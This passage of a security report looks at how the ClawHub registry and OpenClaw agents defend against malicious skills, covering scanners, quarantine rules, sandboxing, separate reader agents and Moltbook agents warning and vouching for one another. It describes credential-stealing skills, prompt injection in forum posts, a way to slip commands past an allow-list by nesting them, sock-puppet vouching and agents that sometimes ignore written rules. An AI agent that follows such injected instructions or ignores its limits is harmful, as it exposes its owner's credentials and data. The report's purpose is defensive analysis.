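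The reviewers could have had much more work. SCS flagged less than 3% of the skills that they did not confirm as malicious, so ordinary ClawHub skills must have been easier to judge than the harmless ones in the test. It also helped that two publishers, one of them ClawHavoc's hightower6eu, were responsible for 88% of the confirmed skills. Once a reviewer has recognised one such skill, the publisher's others should take much less than ten minutes each.

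Reducing false positives would help these reviewers much more than improving detection. With 0.16% of skills malicious, raising SkillDetonate's detection rate from 97% to 100% would leave the share of flagged skills that are actually malicious at about 7%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 44%.

A second scanner could also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 79% of the skills that both flagged would be malicious. Real scanners don't fit this assumption well, because both might flag a legitimate backup tool that handles keys. Requiring both to agree also misses any attack that only one of them recognises. A registry that acted only when VirusTotal and SkillSpector agreed would have caught at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious.

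## Quarantine in registries and on the agent's machine

When a scanner or user flags a skill, the registry can quarantine it by hiding it or blocking its download. This protects people who haven't installed it yet. Anyone who already has it still has to remove it and whatever it left behind, and the harm the skill can do before then depends on how tightly the owner has confined the agent.

### The four-report rule

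At first, ClawHub relied mostly on its users to find bad skills. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), documentation dated 2 February, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish. Any signed-in user could report a skill but had to give a reason, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. Once more than three different users had reported a skill, ClawHub hid it by default. A moderator could then restore it, delete it or ban the publisher.

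These rules could handle an occasional bad skill but not a mass upload. To hide all 386 skills that the ClawHavoc accounts uploaded on 31 January, users would have had to file 1,544 reports. At 20 reports each, that would have taken 78 people, unless moderators closed some reports in the meantime. The one-week rule was also weak, because an attacker can open accounts and wait.

The threshold also let a few accounts hide an honest skill. Someone with four accounts could report a rival's skill from each of them, and ClawHub would hide it before a moderator had looked at the reports. If each account used all the reports it was allowed, the four could hide 20 skills at once. This risk follows from the rule and is not a reported incident. The documentation sets a minimum account age for publishing but mentions none for reporting, so fake accounts may have been quick to set up. Moderators could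 restore the skill and ban the reporters, but only after the skill had been hidden.

Raising the threshold to 50 would make this abuse harder, but a poisoned skill with 30 users might never collect enough reports. It would probably be better if four reports triggered an urgent review, or hid the skill for a day, with a longer removal only if a moderator confirmed the problem. The registry could also give more weight to users whose earlier reports were accurate.

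The current rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, still let signed-in users report skills but give no threshold at which reports automatically hide a skill. A copy on Tessl of ClawHub's staff instructions includes a command that lets moderators confirm a report and hide the skill. ClawHub may have dropped automatic hiding or just stopped publishing the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would not help much, since attackers could find it by reporting a skill of their own.

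### The VirusTotal arrangement

OpenClaw announced automatic screening by VirusTotal on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw described the process for each newly published skill:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with consistent compression and timestamps, so that the same contents always produce the same archive. It adds a file with the publisher's details and the version history.
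2. It calculates a hash of the whole archive.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model reviewer, has already judged that archive, ClawHub uses the existing verdict.
4. If there is no verdict, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan.
5. Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini, starts with SKILL.md and goes on to the scripts and other files it refers to. It summarises what the skill does, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data.
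6. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
7. ClawHub rescans all active skills every day.

The hash lookup saves time but is easy to evade. Because the archive includes the publisher's details, the same poisoned skill uploaded from a second account would have a different hash. ClawHub would then upload the new archive for scanning, and the result would depend on the antivirus engines and Code Insight.

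Daily rescans help when knowledge of a threat improves. Few antivirus engines may detect a new password stealer on Monday, but if most detect it by Friday, a rescan can catch a skill that passed earlier. Rescans would probably not have caught AIR's brand-landingpage skill, whose files never changed.

OpenClaw called the arrangement "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that a harmful instruction in plain language would not match a virus signature. It also expected some false positives and gave publishers an email address for complaints. A less obvious weakness was that the scan ran after publication. The announcement does not make clear whether people could download a skill during its scan, but even an hour's delay could matter during a mass upload.

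### ClawScan and the final verdict

OpenClaw wanted a check for harmful behaviour that antivirus programs don't look for. It first prompted OpenAI's Codex to look for risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security problems. This caught some hostile publishers, but outsiders could not inspect the software.

In June, OpenClaw announced a more open system with NVIDIA. It also moved the check to before publication, as IT Brief UK reported. ClawScan produces the final verdict by giving a Codex agent the results of several scanners and the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. Each published skill gets a Skill Card, which states who published it, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub checks these details instead of copying the publisher's description.

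| When (2026) | Evidence | Who or what decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Users' reports | Four reports, then a moderator | Hidden, restored or deleted |
| 7 February | VirusTotal's scan | Code Insight | Approved, marked with a warning or blocked |
| June | ClawHub's static checks, VirusTotal and SkillSpector | ClawScan | Clean, Suspicious or Malicious |
| Current rules | SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G | ClawScan | Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, with a separate risk level |

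The June system rarely rated skills malicious. Of the 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's published dataset, ClawScan rated 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. One skill had 173 findings from SkillSpector and was still rated only suspicious. Using the malicious rating sparingly protects honest publishers, but owners learn very little from a suspicious rating that applies to 38% of the registry.

Some of these labels were doubtful. On 9 March, before the June system, ClawScan labelled ClawHub's *Ai Security Audit* (2026) "suspicious", although its guidance described the skill as what appeared to be legitimate security audit instructions. The skill referred to an outside threat database without explaining how the agent would reach it. An owner might well want to ask the author about that, but the gap could just as easily be poor documentation as an attack.

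The current rules separate how much power a skill has from how worried the owner should be. A skill that publishes articles through the owner's account might carry a medium risk level and the status "Review", even though it does exactly what its author claims. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines the statuses as follows:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | ClawHub found nothing above low risk |
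| Review | The skill may be legitimate, but the owner should read the findings first |
| Warn | There is a serious concern, and the owner should take extra care |
| Malicious | The owner should not install it |
| Pending | The audits have not finished |
| Error | ClawHub could not complete the audit |

The last two statuses matter because a registry must also decide what to do with a skill it hasn't managed to check. Blocking the skill delays honest updates, including security fixes, while releasing it gives attackers a reason to make their skills hard to scan. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, an older set of rules found in a fork of the registry's code, kept new uploads pending until the language-model review was complete. This is safer, but it depends on the reviews finishing. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a diagnostic procedure for scans that time out, and one of its test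 cases is a single-file skill of less than 8 kilobytes.

ClawHub is stricter about compiled Python files. The version of A.I.G (the AI-Infra-Guard scanner from the previous section) that ClawHub uses can't inspect them, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains one until Tencent fixes the problem. This is only a small inconvenience for honest authors, because Python can regenerate the compiled file from the source code. A similar rule for very large text files would have stopped omnicogg, which had a padded README.

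#### VirusTotal's disappearance from the list

VirusTotal no longer seems to be part of these audits. ClawHub's *Security Audits*, an early version of the guide, listed SkillSpector and VirusTotal as sources of evidence. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a later version, added A.I.G. The current version omits VirusTotal, and no headline on OpenClaw's blog announces its removal. The diagnostic procedure lists four scanners (ClawHub's static checks, A.I.G, SkillSpector and one called Endor), which suggests that VirusTotal was dropped from the checking process and not just the public page.

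If so, this could be a real loss, because VirusTotal had flagged most of the skills that ClawScan rated malicious in June, while SkillSpector had flagged very few. VirusTotal's agreement with ClawScan may be partly circular, since ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before giving a verdict. But A.I.G checks an agent's instructions for weaknesses, so it is not an obvious replacement for a service that recognises known malware. Endor or the static checks may fill the gap, though OpenClaw doesn't explain in the guide what Endor does.

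### Holds, bans and appeals

Blocking one skill does little if its publisher has hundreds more. The older rules therefore put a hold on any publisher whose upload matched a known malicious pattern in ClawHub's static scan. The hold hid all of that publisher's skills, and anything they published afterwards started out hidden too. A single match would have hidden all 354 ClawHavoc skills that hightower6eu uploaded.

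An honest publisher pays a high price for the same mistake. Suppose the static scan wrongly matches one harmless skill in 1,000 and a publisher has 50 skills. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one skill triggers a hold is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

and the hold then hides all 50. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but the arithmetic shows why only strong evidence should trigger a hold. ClawHub seems to have recognised this. Under the older rules, merely suspicious patterns did not hide anything, and neither did a verdict from Code Insight on its own.

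An administrator could lift a mistaken hold, which restored the publisher's other skills except any that ClawHub had hidden for separate reasons. The documentation's example is a false positive caused by a security tool. Such tools are likely to be flagged by mistake because they often contain samples of the attacks they detect.

ClawHub's current rules still include holds, and it also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. If the signs are strong enough for a possible ban, ClawHub can send an automatic warning with a deadline. If they are still that strong at the next eligible check after the deadline, it may act against the account automatically. Weaker signs don't count towards automatic action. The warning gives an honest publisher a chance to fix a problem, and the delay need not endanger users because ClawHub can block a malicious skill separately.

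Banned publishers can use an appeal form, but OpenClaw sets no deadline for a reply in these rules. If ClawHub has only blocked one version, the publisher can download the scan results, correct the skill and upload it with a new version number. Honest authors need these results to fix mistakes, but attackers can also use them to change a skill until the scanners no longer flag it. ClawHub could reduce that risk by giving less detail to publishers with several malicious verdicts, although they could get around this with a new account.

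### Why delisting is not a recall

When ClawHub removes a skill from its catalogue, the copies on people's machines remain. OpenClaw's installer blocks any release that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined, as OpenClaw demonstrated in May, but this only protects people who try to install the skill after it has been marked. An agent that already has the skill may keep using it for months.

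Many copies of a skill could remain on users' machines after a registry removes it. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) puts installations from the ClawHavoc campaign at 247,000. Rotifer, which makes a skill scanner, reports that ClawHub delisted its most popular skill after 311,000 downloads. Both figures show that a registry may act long after a skill has become popular, but neither counts infected machines, and a delisted skill isn't necessarily malicious.

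To recall a skill that agents have already installed, ClawHub would need to know which agents had installed which version, or each agent would need to check its installed skills regularly against a list of withdrawn ones. The second option is better for privacy, because the agent can download the whole list without telling ClawHub what it has installed. OpenClaw's current moderation rules mention emails to the publishers of blocked skills but no notice to the people who installed them, so an owner may hear about a bad skill only from the news.

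### Cleaning an affected machine

A full clean-up has to deal with everything the skill may have changed, and the order matters:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the internet.
2. On a device that never had the skill, revoke the credentials the agent could reach and sign out of any open sessions.
3. Delete the skill and any programs it installed.
4. Delete unfamiliar scheduled jobs, both in the operating system and in OpenClaw, and any messaging connections that the owner didn't add.
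5. Restore the identity and memory files from a copy made before the skill arrived. Check the agent's other skills too, because an agent can edit them.
6. Give the agent new credentials.

A thief can use a stolen password immediately, so it makes sense to revoke the old credentials early. But the owner should not put new ones on the machine until it is clean, or the malware may steal those too. In a case like Zenity's scenario, the owner has to remove the scheduled jobs before repairing SOUL.md. If the skill ran malware, AIR's advice to reinstall the operating system also applies.

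Unit 42 describes a group of skills from the publisher krajekisbtc that stole the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets. An owner can't change a wallet's private key as they would a password, so the only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

Auth0, which sells login software, recommends giving the agent its own limited set of credentials and making them easy to replace. This preparation makes the clean-up much easier because the owner has only a short list to revoke and doesn't have to wonder whether the agent saw other passwords, such as the one for a bank account.

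### The lethal trifecta

Confinement limits the damage a malicious skill can do before anyone detects it. Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outward communication is a useful guide to what to restrict. To steal a tax return through an agent, an attacker must get an instruction to the agent, have it read the document and have it send the document out, so the theft should fail if the agent lacks any one of the three.

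Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) pointed out in January that OpenClaw can browse the web, read files and send email. These abilities are part of its intended use and the reason people want it, so every restriction on them takes something away from the owner.

| Measure | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
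|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced list of permitted commands | Limits the programs that can read it | Still reaches the agent | Limits the programs that can send anything |
| OpenClaw's sandbox with its default settings | Keeps the agent's workspace out of reach | Still reaches the agent | Cuts off network access for sandboxed tools |
| Network limited to approved addresses | Still within reach | Blocks unapproved sites | Allows only approved destinations |
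| Narrow credentials | Removes accounts the agent does not need | Still reaches the agent | Removes sending, if the credentials are read-only |
| Separate reader without tools | Keeps it away from the reader | Keeps the original posts away from the main agent | Prevents the reader from sending anything |

The trifecta is mainly about theft. An agent with no way to contact anyone could still delete its owner's photographs, so the owner also needs backups and limits on what the agent can change.

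#### Permission lists and approval prompts

The agent's software has to enforce a permission list, because a model may ignore a written rule, as the agents in *Skill-Inject* sometimes did. The software then blocks any command the list does not permit, even if a skill has caused the model to try to run it.

Such a list is only as reliable as the software's interpretation of each command. If the owner forbids a program that deletes files, an attacker can place the deletion inside another command that starts a new shell, and a simple filter will check only the outer command. The OpenClaw project says its software now examines the inner commands in common cases. For PowerShell, the Windows command language, the software doesn't allow forms that it can't interpret.

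The remaining decisions go to the owner, which brings back the problem of people approving whatever appears on the screen. OpenClaw acknowledges that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them and that users soon switch them off, so it offers an optional automatic mode. According to its summary, fixed rules run first, a reviewer then considers low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and people remain involved. This should reduce the number of prompts, but the owner now relies on the reviewer to recognise risky commands, and a skill's author might be able to mislead the reviewer.

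#### The sandbox and its defaults

OpenClaw's *Configuration* confirms that the sandbox is still off by default. Once the owner turns it on, OpenClaw runs the tools in an isolated Docker container. The tools have no network access, a read-only system and none of the special privileges Linux can grant a program. They also can't see the agent's ordinary workspace, so a script like the Church of Molt's could not rewrite the SOUL.md file stored there.

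If the weather skill's script contacts a forecasting service from inside the sandbox, the request fails and the owner in Porto gets no forecast for tomorrow. The owner would have to open the network or give the agent another way to fetch the forecast. Many owners will presumably choose the quickest fix and turn the sandbox off again. A better default might be a sandbox that is on from the start and prompts the owner once for the addresses each skill needs.

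OpenClaw also warns that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". The gateway, OpenClaw's central program, stays outside it, and the owner can share folders with the tools inside. Shared folders can also connect sandboxes that look separate. Docker's own agent sandboxes can share a store of skills, which is read-only by default. If the owner lets one sandbox write to the store, a compromised agent there could change the skills that other sandboxes load, even those with read-only access, and so poison the other agents without sending them a message.

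#### Network limits

Restricting an agent to safe addresses is hard because a website's numerical address can change after a program checks it but before the program connects. A hostile site could use this gap to direct the agent to a private service on the owner's network. To address this, OpenClaw uses a component called Proxyline to send connections through a proxy server that the owner chooses. The proxy can apply the address rules at the moment of connection.

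Proxyline mainly covers connections that OpenClaw itself makes. The OpenClaw project acknowledges that separate programs can bypass Proxyline, and a script bundled with a poisoned skill often runs as one. Restricting network access for the whole sandbox or machine would be safer because it would also cover the script.

Stolen data can also leave through an approved address. The krajekisbtc skills sent private keys out through Telegram, which many owners use to talk to their agents and would therefore allow. A sandbox handles this better than one list of approved addresses for the whole machine, because the gateway can keep exchanging messages with Telegram from outside the sandbox while the skill's tools inside it have no network connection.

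#### A separate reader for untrusted posts

An agent that visits Moltbook can use a second agent, with no access to private files or tools, to read the posts. The second agent writes a summary, and the main agent sees only the summary. This follows the advice in Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* to keep authenticated commands and outside information in separate channels instead of relying on the wording of a prompt to separate them.

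A skill by leegonzales in *Moltbook Enclave* comes close to this design. Its script removes code, web addresses and some familiar injection phrases from Moltbook posts, and shortens long posts. A reading agent in its own session then writes a digest for the main agent. The main agent can post by saving text to a file for the reading agent to publish later.

The separation is weaker than the skill's description suggests. The reading agent has a tool for running the script and holds the access key for the Moltbook account. In the suggested setup, only a written instruction keeps it from opening other files, so a hostile post might persuade it to open them unless the owner also uses a sandbox. The digest is another weak point, because a reading agent misled by a post could repeat the hostile request there in its own words.

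ZoneClaw, Ma and colleagues' memory defence, relies on the same kind of separation. In their own tests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 77.5% to 1.3%, and the agent still completed 95% of its owner's tasks, so separation need not make an agent much less useful.

The Moltbook skill has a more obvious drawback. It removes code and links from every post, so an agent that visits the forum for programming advice would get the explanation but not the code.

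## Warnings, audits and vouching among agents

Agents can also try to protect one another by warning about dangerous skills, publishing audit results, or vouching for skills they have checked. Some accounts on Moltbook compared this to an immune system, in which many independent participants recognise a threat, alert the others and remember it without a central authority. The best-known example is a warning from 30 January 2026, the day before the main ClawHavoc upload.

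### Rufio's scan and eudaemon_0's warning

An account called eudaemon_0 posted the warning under the title "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". A binary is a compiled program, and eudaemon_0 was complaining that agents installed skills with no signature to show who had written them. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reprints a shortened version of the post, in which eudaemon_0 reports that an agent called Rufio had scanned all 286 skills on ClawdHub with YARA rules and found one credential stealer posing as a weather skill. The skill read the file where the agent kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside website.

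The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026) reported the same day that the registry had removed the skill. It also repeated eudaemon_0's estimate that such a skill could compromise 126 agents, which assumes that 10% of Moltbook's 1,261 registered agents would install it. It is unclear who runs The AI Times.

The warning was probably accurate. Koi's audit, published two days later, also found a weather tool that sent the agent's credentials to an outside address, most likely the same skill or a copy. The weather disguise alone isn't enough to link them, because attackers used it more than once. VirusTotal (2026) described a skill called evilweather that added a login key to the owner's machine so that the attacker could get back in without the agent.

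It is less certain that Rufio's scan was complete. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* lists four other malicious skills that appeared between 27 and 29 January. Rufio may have run the scan before they appeared, or the rules may have missed them. Koi also counted 2,857 skills on the registry, ten times as many as Rufio. The ClawHavoc upload explains little of that difference, so Rufio may have scanned only part of the registry.

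Rufio's rules do not seem to be public, so nobody else can repeat the scan. Public YARA rules flagged most of the harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. A single hit among 286 skills therefore suggests that Rufio's rules were unusually narrow or that someone checked the alerts before reporting them.

That someone could have been a person. An owner may have written the rules, told Rufio to run them or dictated eudaemon_0's post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-directed ones by the timing of their posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals, $\sigma$, by their mean, $\mu$:

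$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The method can't show who chose an account's subject, because an owner can dictate a post that goes out on a timer. Li also cites reporting that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent, a flaw that was still open when the warning appeared. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) also notes that it did not verify that the accounts it studied were non-human.

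A warning is just as useful to an owner whether an agent or a person wrote it, but the case is poor evidence that agents developed a defence on their own.

### Chains of vouchers and other proposals

The post called for signed skills, "isnad chains", permission manifests and community audits. In Islamic scholarship, an isnad is the list of people who passed on a hadith, a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Scholars judge the report partly by the reliability of each person on the list. A skill's isnad would record who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it.

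Suppose Ana writes a weather skill, Ben audits it and Carla vouches for Ben's audit. Before installing it, the agent in Porto checks the record of all three. Each of them must sign the hash of the exact files. If $r_i$ is the reliability of person $i$, a cautious agent would trust the chain no more than its least reliable member:

$$T \le \min(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n)$$

*Grading the Narrators*, a framework from July 2026, applies this weakest-link rule to factual claims passed between agents. It gives more credit to claims supported by separate chains, and it rates a claim's content separately from the people who passed it on. A vouching scheme for skills would need that separation too, because Ana, Ben and Carla could all be honest and still have missed a hostile line in a bundled script.

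In *Moltbook Weekly*, BornAgainBeardy (2026), an agent whose owner asked it to cover the forum, reports that the replies to eudaemon_0 proposed several alternatives. One group wanted to begin with a few trusted auditors, including eudaemon_0, Rufio and an account called Mark_Crystal, who would build a network of trust. This would be simple to start, but eudaemon_0 had become known for spreading a warning, which doesn't show that it can audit code.

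BornAgainBeardy asked for Rufio's scanning rules to be public. Public rules let anyone repeat a scan and correct its mistakes. They also let an attacker test a skill against them before publishing it, although attackers can already do similar tests with public scanners.

Moltbook's official account was among those that favoured permission manifests as a first step. A manifest is a file in which a skill's author declares what the skill needs to access. If the manifest for a text-formatting tool lists access to stored passwords, an agent has good reason to reject the tool. A dishonest author could leave that entry out, so the manifest protects the owner only if the software blocks any access the manifest doesn't list.

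Others wanted to use a blockchain, a shared transaction record that no single company controls. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for agents to judge one another by client feedback or technical checks of their work. One supporter argued that 847 undisputed transactions over six months should count for more than being vouched for by three others. Such a history might help an agent choose a trading partner, but one operator could produce it by trading between its own accounts. A good transaction history also doesn't show whether anybody has read the skill.

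#### Bets and bonds

An account called bicep suggested letting agents bet on whether a skill is malicious. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the skill turns out to be malicious. That price implies a probability of about 5%. An agent that reads the code and finds a password stealer can expect to profit from buying the contract, which gives it a reason to do the audit. Its purchases also push the price up, which warns others.

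The market still depends on a trusted auditor to decide whether the skill was malicious. The publisher also has an unfair advantage, because it could buy contracts that pay out if its own harmless skill is later found malicious, then release a hostile version and profit from both the contracts and the stolen passwords.

SkillBond instead requires publishers to deposit at least $25 with each skill. If the skill proves unsafe, the publisher can lose the deposit, with 80% going to whoever reported the skill and 20% to an insurance fund. At $25 per skill, the account that uploaded 354 ClawHavoc skills would have needed $8,850, which might have discouraged a bulk upload. But for a single carefully made skill, $25 is trivial for a criminal who already pays at least $500 a month for malware. Unless the rules prevent it, the publisher could even report its own skill from a second account and recover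 $20.

A committee decides on penalties at first. SkillBond explains that handing these decisions to all participants immediately would be "gameable".

### Defensive skills

Some developers turned these ideas into skills that an agent can install for protection. *isnad-scan* searches a skill's folder for more than 69 suspicious patterns, such as attempts to override instructions or read passwords. OpenClaw Skills describes *arc-trust-verifier* as checking file hashes and dependencies, but also counting mentions and upvotes on Moltbook as signs of trust. Open Skill Index lists *attestation-chain-auditor*, which looks for gaps and expired links in chains of vouching. Its author warns that a chain can be formally valid yet "practically meaningless".

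An owner who installs a skill to scan other skills has to trust the scanner's author, who is also a stranger. A hostile scanner would be particularly dangerous because the owner expects it to open other skills' files and can't easily tell whether it is inspecting them or stealing their contents. It could also approve the attacker's other skills.

Even a scanner that isn't malicious can expose the agent to attack. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *isnad-scan* (2026) rated that skill safe, but noted that scanning outside content makes indirect prompt injection possible. If the scanner prints a suspicious line in its report, the agent reads the line along with the verdict. It would be safer to run the scanner in a sandbox without credentials and pass only a short verdict to the main agent.

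Zenity Labs described a shared threat feed that agents could contribute to through a dedicated skill. People still reviewed the findings, which keeps out some false alarms but makes the feed depend more on people than the immune analogy suggests.

### Did agents warn one another?

Two research teams looked for warnings across the whole forum. Both used the archive that Riegler and Gautam had collected, so their results are not independent.

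#### Cautionary replies to instructions

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They gave each post a score for instruction-like language:

$$\mathrm{AIRS} = \frac{\text{number of listed words and phrases}}{\text{total number of tokens}}$$

Any post that scored above zero counted as "action-inducing", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. The word list includes "do", "use", "run" and "should", so "I use a calendar" could count as an instruction.

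Manik and Wang also sorted the comments by keyword. Words such as "unsafe" or "risky" marked a comment as cautionary, and phrases such as "good idea" marked it as an endorsement. Their chart shows that instruction-like posts received a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts, but their text does not give the size of the increase. Across all posts, endorsements outnumbered cautions, and most comments were neither.

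They interpret the increase as early evidence that agents regulate one another, but the increase could also reflect what the posts were about. The eudaemon_0 warning contains the word "run", so it would count as an instruction. A reply agreeing that unsigned skills are "risky" would count as a caution against the post, even though the reply supports the post. Enough conversations like this would raise the share of cautionary replies even if no one had challenged a dangerous instruction.

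The sample also contains only about one comment for every seven posts, so it may leave out most of the conversation. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they could not see whether any agent carried out an instruction, so they also couldn't tell whether a warning had stopped an agent from doing so.

#### Replies to attacks

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked specifically at attacks. They analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days, using pattern matching to identify attacks such as prompt injection and attempts to persuade agents to abandon their safety rules. They classified the responses to these posts as follows:

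| Response to an attack post | Share |
|---|---|
| Philosophical discussion | 17.0% |
| Defensive, such as a warning or report | 7.5% |
| Compliant | 4.9% |
| None of these | 70.6% |

Attack posts averaged eight comments. If the percentages apply to all those comments, the average attack post received 0.6 warnings and 0.4 compliant replies. Many agents would therefore have read an attack without seeing a warning. A compliant reply is only text, so the 4.9% does not measure how many agents did what the attacker wanted.

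Zhang, Mei and colleagues suggest that agents discussed attacks philosophically because they mistook them for interesting ideas. Some probably did, but about half the comments in the archive were exact duplicates. One contemplative passage appeared 10,637 times, making up about 3% of all comments. If an automated account posted it under many attack posts, it could have inflated the 17.0% figure without any agent considering the attacks.

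Pattern matching can also misclassify a warning as an attack. One post that was counted as prompt injection described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it, so it was both a bug report and a usable attack. A post that quoted someone else's injection to warn about it might also match.

#### Why attack posts scored so highly

Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for ordinary posts. This sixfold difference depends heavily on four posts with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000. The researchers found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments together. Even if all of these were posts, those four would account for at least 56% of the attack posts' total score. Without them, the average would be at most about 136, which is 2.6 times the ordinary figure, and lower if many of the attacks were comments.

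The votes may not have been genuine either, though even a faked score can push an attack up the feed. The voting flaw let one account send many votes at once, and the highest-scoring post had 27 upvotes for every agent in the dataset. Registered agents that never posted could also have voted, but manipulation seems at least as likely.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues also found signs of coordination in 3,734 accounts, or 13.7%. The signs included duplicate posts, matching hours of activity and names that differed only by a number. One set had 141 numbered versions of the same name. The true share could be higher or lower. Some of these accounts may be independent, since the researchers also treated replying to one's own posts as a sign of coordination, and an operator who used unrelated names and schedules might have escaped detection.

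A few accounts can dominate the replies as well as the posts. Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments in the sample, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook's central authority intervened, a drop that the agents' votes and warnings had not achieved.

### How far the immune analogy holds

The comparison is strongest on recognition, because some agents can identify an attack and describe it usefully. Zenity Labs saw agents explain in the comments how a post was using claims of popularity to collect votes, and others warned about an attempt to steal cryptocurrency. But the 7.5% defensive response rate suggests that agents warn others this way too rarely for other agents to depend on it.

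The median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds, so a warning could appear almost immediately. But it helps only agents that read the comments after it is posted. Dube and colleagues found that 1% of agents produced 76% of all interactions, so a warning's reach may depend on whether one of these very active agents repeats it.

Agents' memory is an unreliable place to keep warnings. Dube and colleagues conclude that individual agents lack lasting social memory, and that what they write depends mostly on the text currently in their context. An agent can save a warning to a file, but it can save a false one just as easily, and the false-memory tests on OpenClaw showed that agents rely strongly on such notes. A shared list of hashes is more dependable but matches only exact copies.

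Agents have little power to quarantine a skill. An agent can refuse to install one, but only the registry can block it for everyone, and another agent's owner decides whether to remove that agent's copy. The AI Times reported that the weather skill had been removed, but did not attribute the removal to eudaemon_0's warning.

False warnings can harm honest skills. If a scan of 286 skills had a false-positive rate of 2%, it would flag about six harmless skills alongside the one credential stealer. Their authors might have no way to appeal on a forum. Under ClawHub's early four-report rule, a few such accusations could have led to removals.

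The biggest difference is that a body's cells generally share an interest in its survival, whereas Moltbook's accounts belong to people with competing interests. An attacker can also add as many accounts as the platform allows.

#### Late, distorted and forged warnings

A warning arrives after somebody has found the threat, so it can't help agents that were exposed earlier. An agent that installed the weather skill on 28 January could have lost its keys before eudaemon_0 posted anything. The warning also didn't require anyone to act, and ClawHub accepted hundreds of ClawHavoc skills the next day. The poisoned Paperclip skills were removed from skills.sh only after a security company's report.

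Warnings can also change as people and agents repeat them. Cai (2026) wrote about the weather skill in *The Supply Chain Attack on AI Agents* with the help of his OpenClaw agent. The post credits eudaemon_0 instead of Rufio with the discovery and dates it to "last week", although the warning was more than three weeks old. Its invented example of an isnad chain also lists eudaemon_0 as an author of the weather skill. A reader who took the example literally could blame the account that had spread the warning.

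A warning that quotes a malicious instruction can spread the attack. An agent that never saw the original post may read the instruction in a comment explaining why it is dangerous, and follow it. A safer warning would give the skill's name, version and hash, and describe the harm without quoting the instruction.

An attacker could post a false warning that a popular skill steals passwords and recommend a "clean" replacement that contains malware. This would work like the false prerequisite in ClawHavoc, but with a more persuasive reason to install the malware. This attack is hypothetical, but agents that had learned to act quickly on warnings would be especially vulnerable to it.

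### Ten vouchers, one operator

Suppose an agent installs a skill only if ten accounts have vouched for it. Suppose also that a typical reviewer misses a poisoned skill 20% of the time. If $k$ reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$P = 0.2^k$$

With ten reviewers, this is about one in ten million. But ten accounts count as ten independent reviewers only if different people control them and the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes.

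| Who controls the ten accounts | Chance that all ten approve the poisoned skill |
|---|---|
| Ten people whose reviews are independent | About 1 in 10 million |
| One honest person whose agents always reach the same verdict | 1 in 5 |
| The attacker | Certain, if the attacker wants it |

When ten accounts approve a skill, an agent cannot tell whether they belong to independent reviewers, to one owner with ten agents, or to someone running sock puppets. An owner whose ten agents all use the same model and settings may be publishing one review ten times without any dishonesty. Approval from sock puppets provides no evidence that the skill is safe. Ten accounts are not difficult to create, since the largest set of numbered names on Moltbook had 141 accounts.

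A longer chain wouldn't help, because the sock puppets can vouch for one another. Requiring a track record would help less than one might expect, because at Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.16% malicious skills, an account that approved everything unread would be right 99.84% of the time. A useful reputation score therefore has to reward reviewers for catching malicious skills, and penalise them far more for approving a bad skill than it rewards them for approving a good one.

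ClawTrust, a reputation scheme that agents can install as a skill, advertises that every vote and every "heartbeat" makes an agent worth more. If heartbeats count towards an agent's reputation score, a sock puppet could become more trusted partly by staying switched on.

The best remedy is to count owners instead of accounts. Moltbook has verified links between some agents and their human owners, and a scheme could give each owner one vote. Attackers could still buy or borrow identities, but ten identities would be harder to get than ten new agent accounts. An agent could also insist on at least one reviewer chosen by its owner, because no number of sock puppets could replace that reviewer.

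### The case for community warnings

Rufio's scan may have found a real credential stealer before any security company published its findings on ClawHub. An agent can easily scan a few hundred skills and repeat the scan every day. Koi's agent-assisted audit is a promising model because it combined the agent's speed with human judgement.

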